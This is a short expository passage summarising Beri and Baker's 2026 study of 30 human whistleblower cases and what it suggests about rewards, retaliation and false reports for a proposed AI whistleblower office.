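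Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage of penalties than the SEC does, unless the penalties are high enough to make up the difference. They studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, mostly in the United States. At least 87% seemed to have moral motives, and 27% had financial ones. But only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how many people a large reward would attract.

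In the same cases, at least 13 of the 30 people hesitated to speak up because they feared retaliation, while only two hesitated because they worried about how it would affect the organisation. This fits the earlier comparison of the two channels for ordinary employees. The fear was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation. However, all 30 eventually spoke up, so these cases also leave out people whom money kept quiet.

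Large rewards could also attract false reports or make people less willing to act on conscience alone. Beri and Baker think a well-staffed office could reject most false reports, and they say experiments on whether rewards weaken conscience have had conflicting results. A reward would not help an evaluator who objects to a lawful release, because there would be no penalty from which to pay it.
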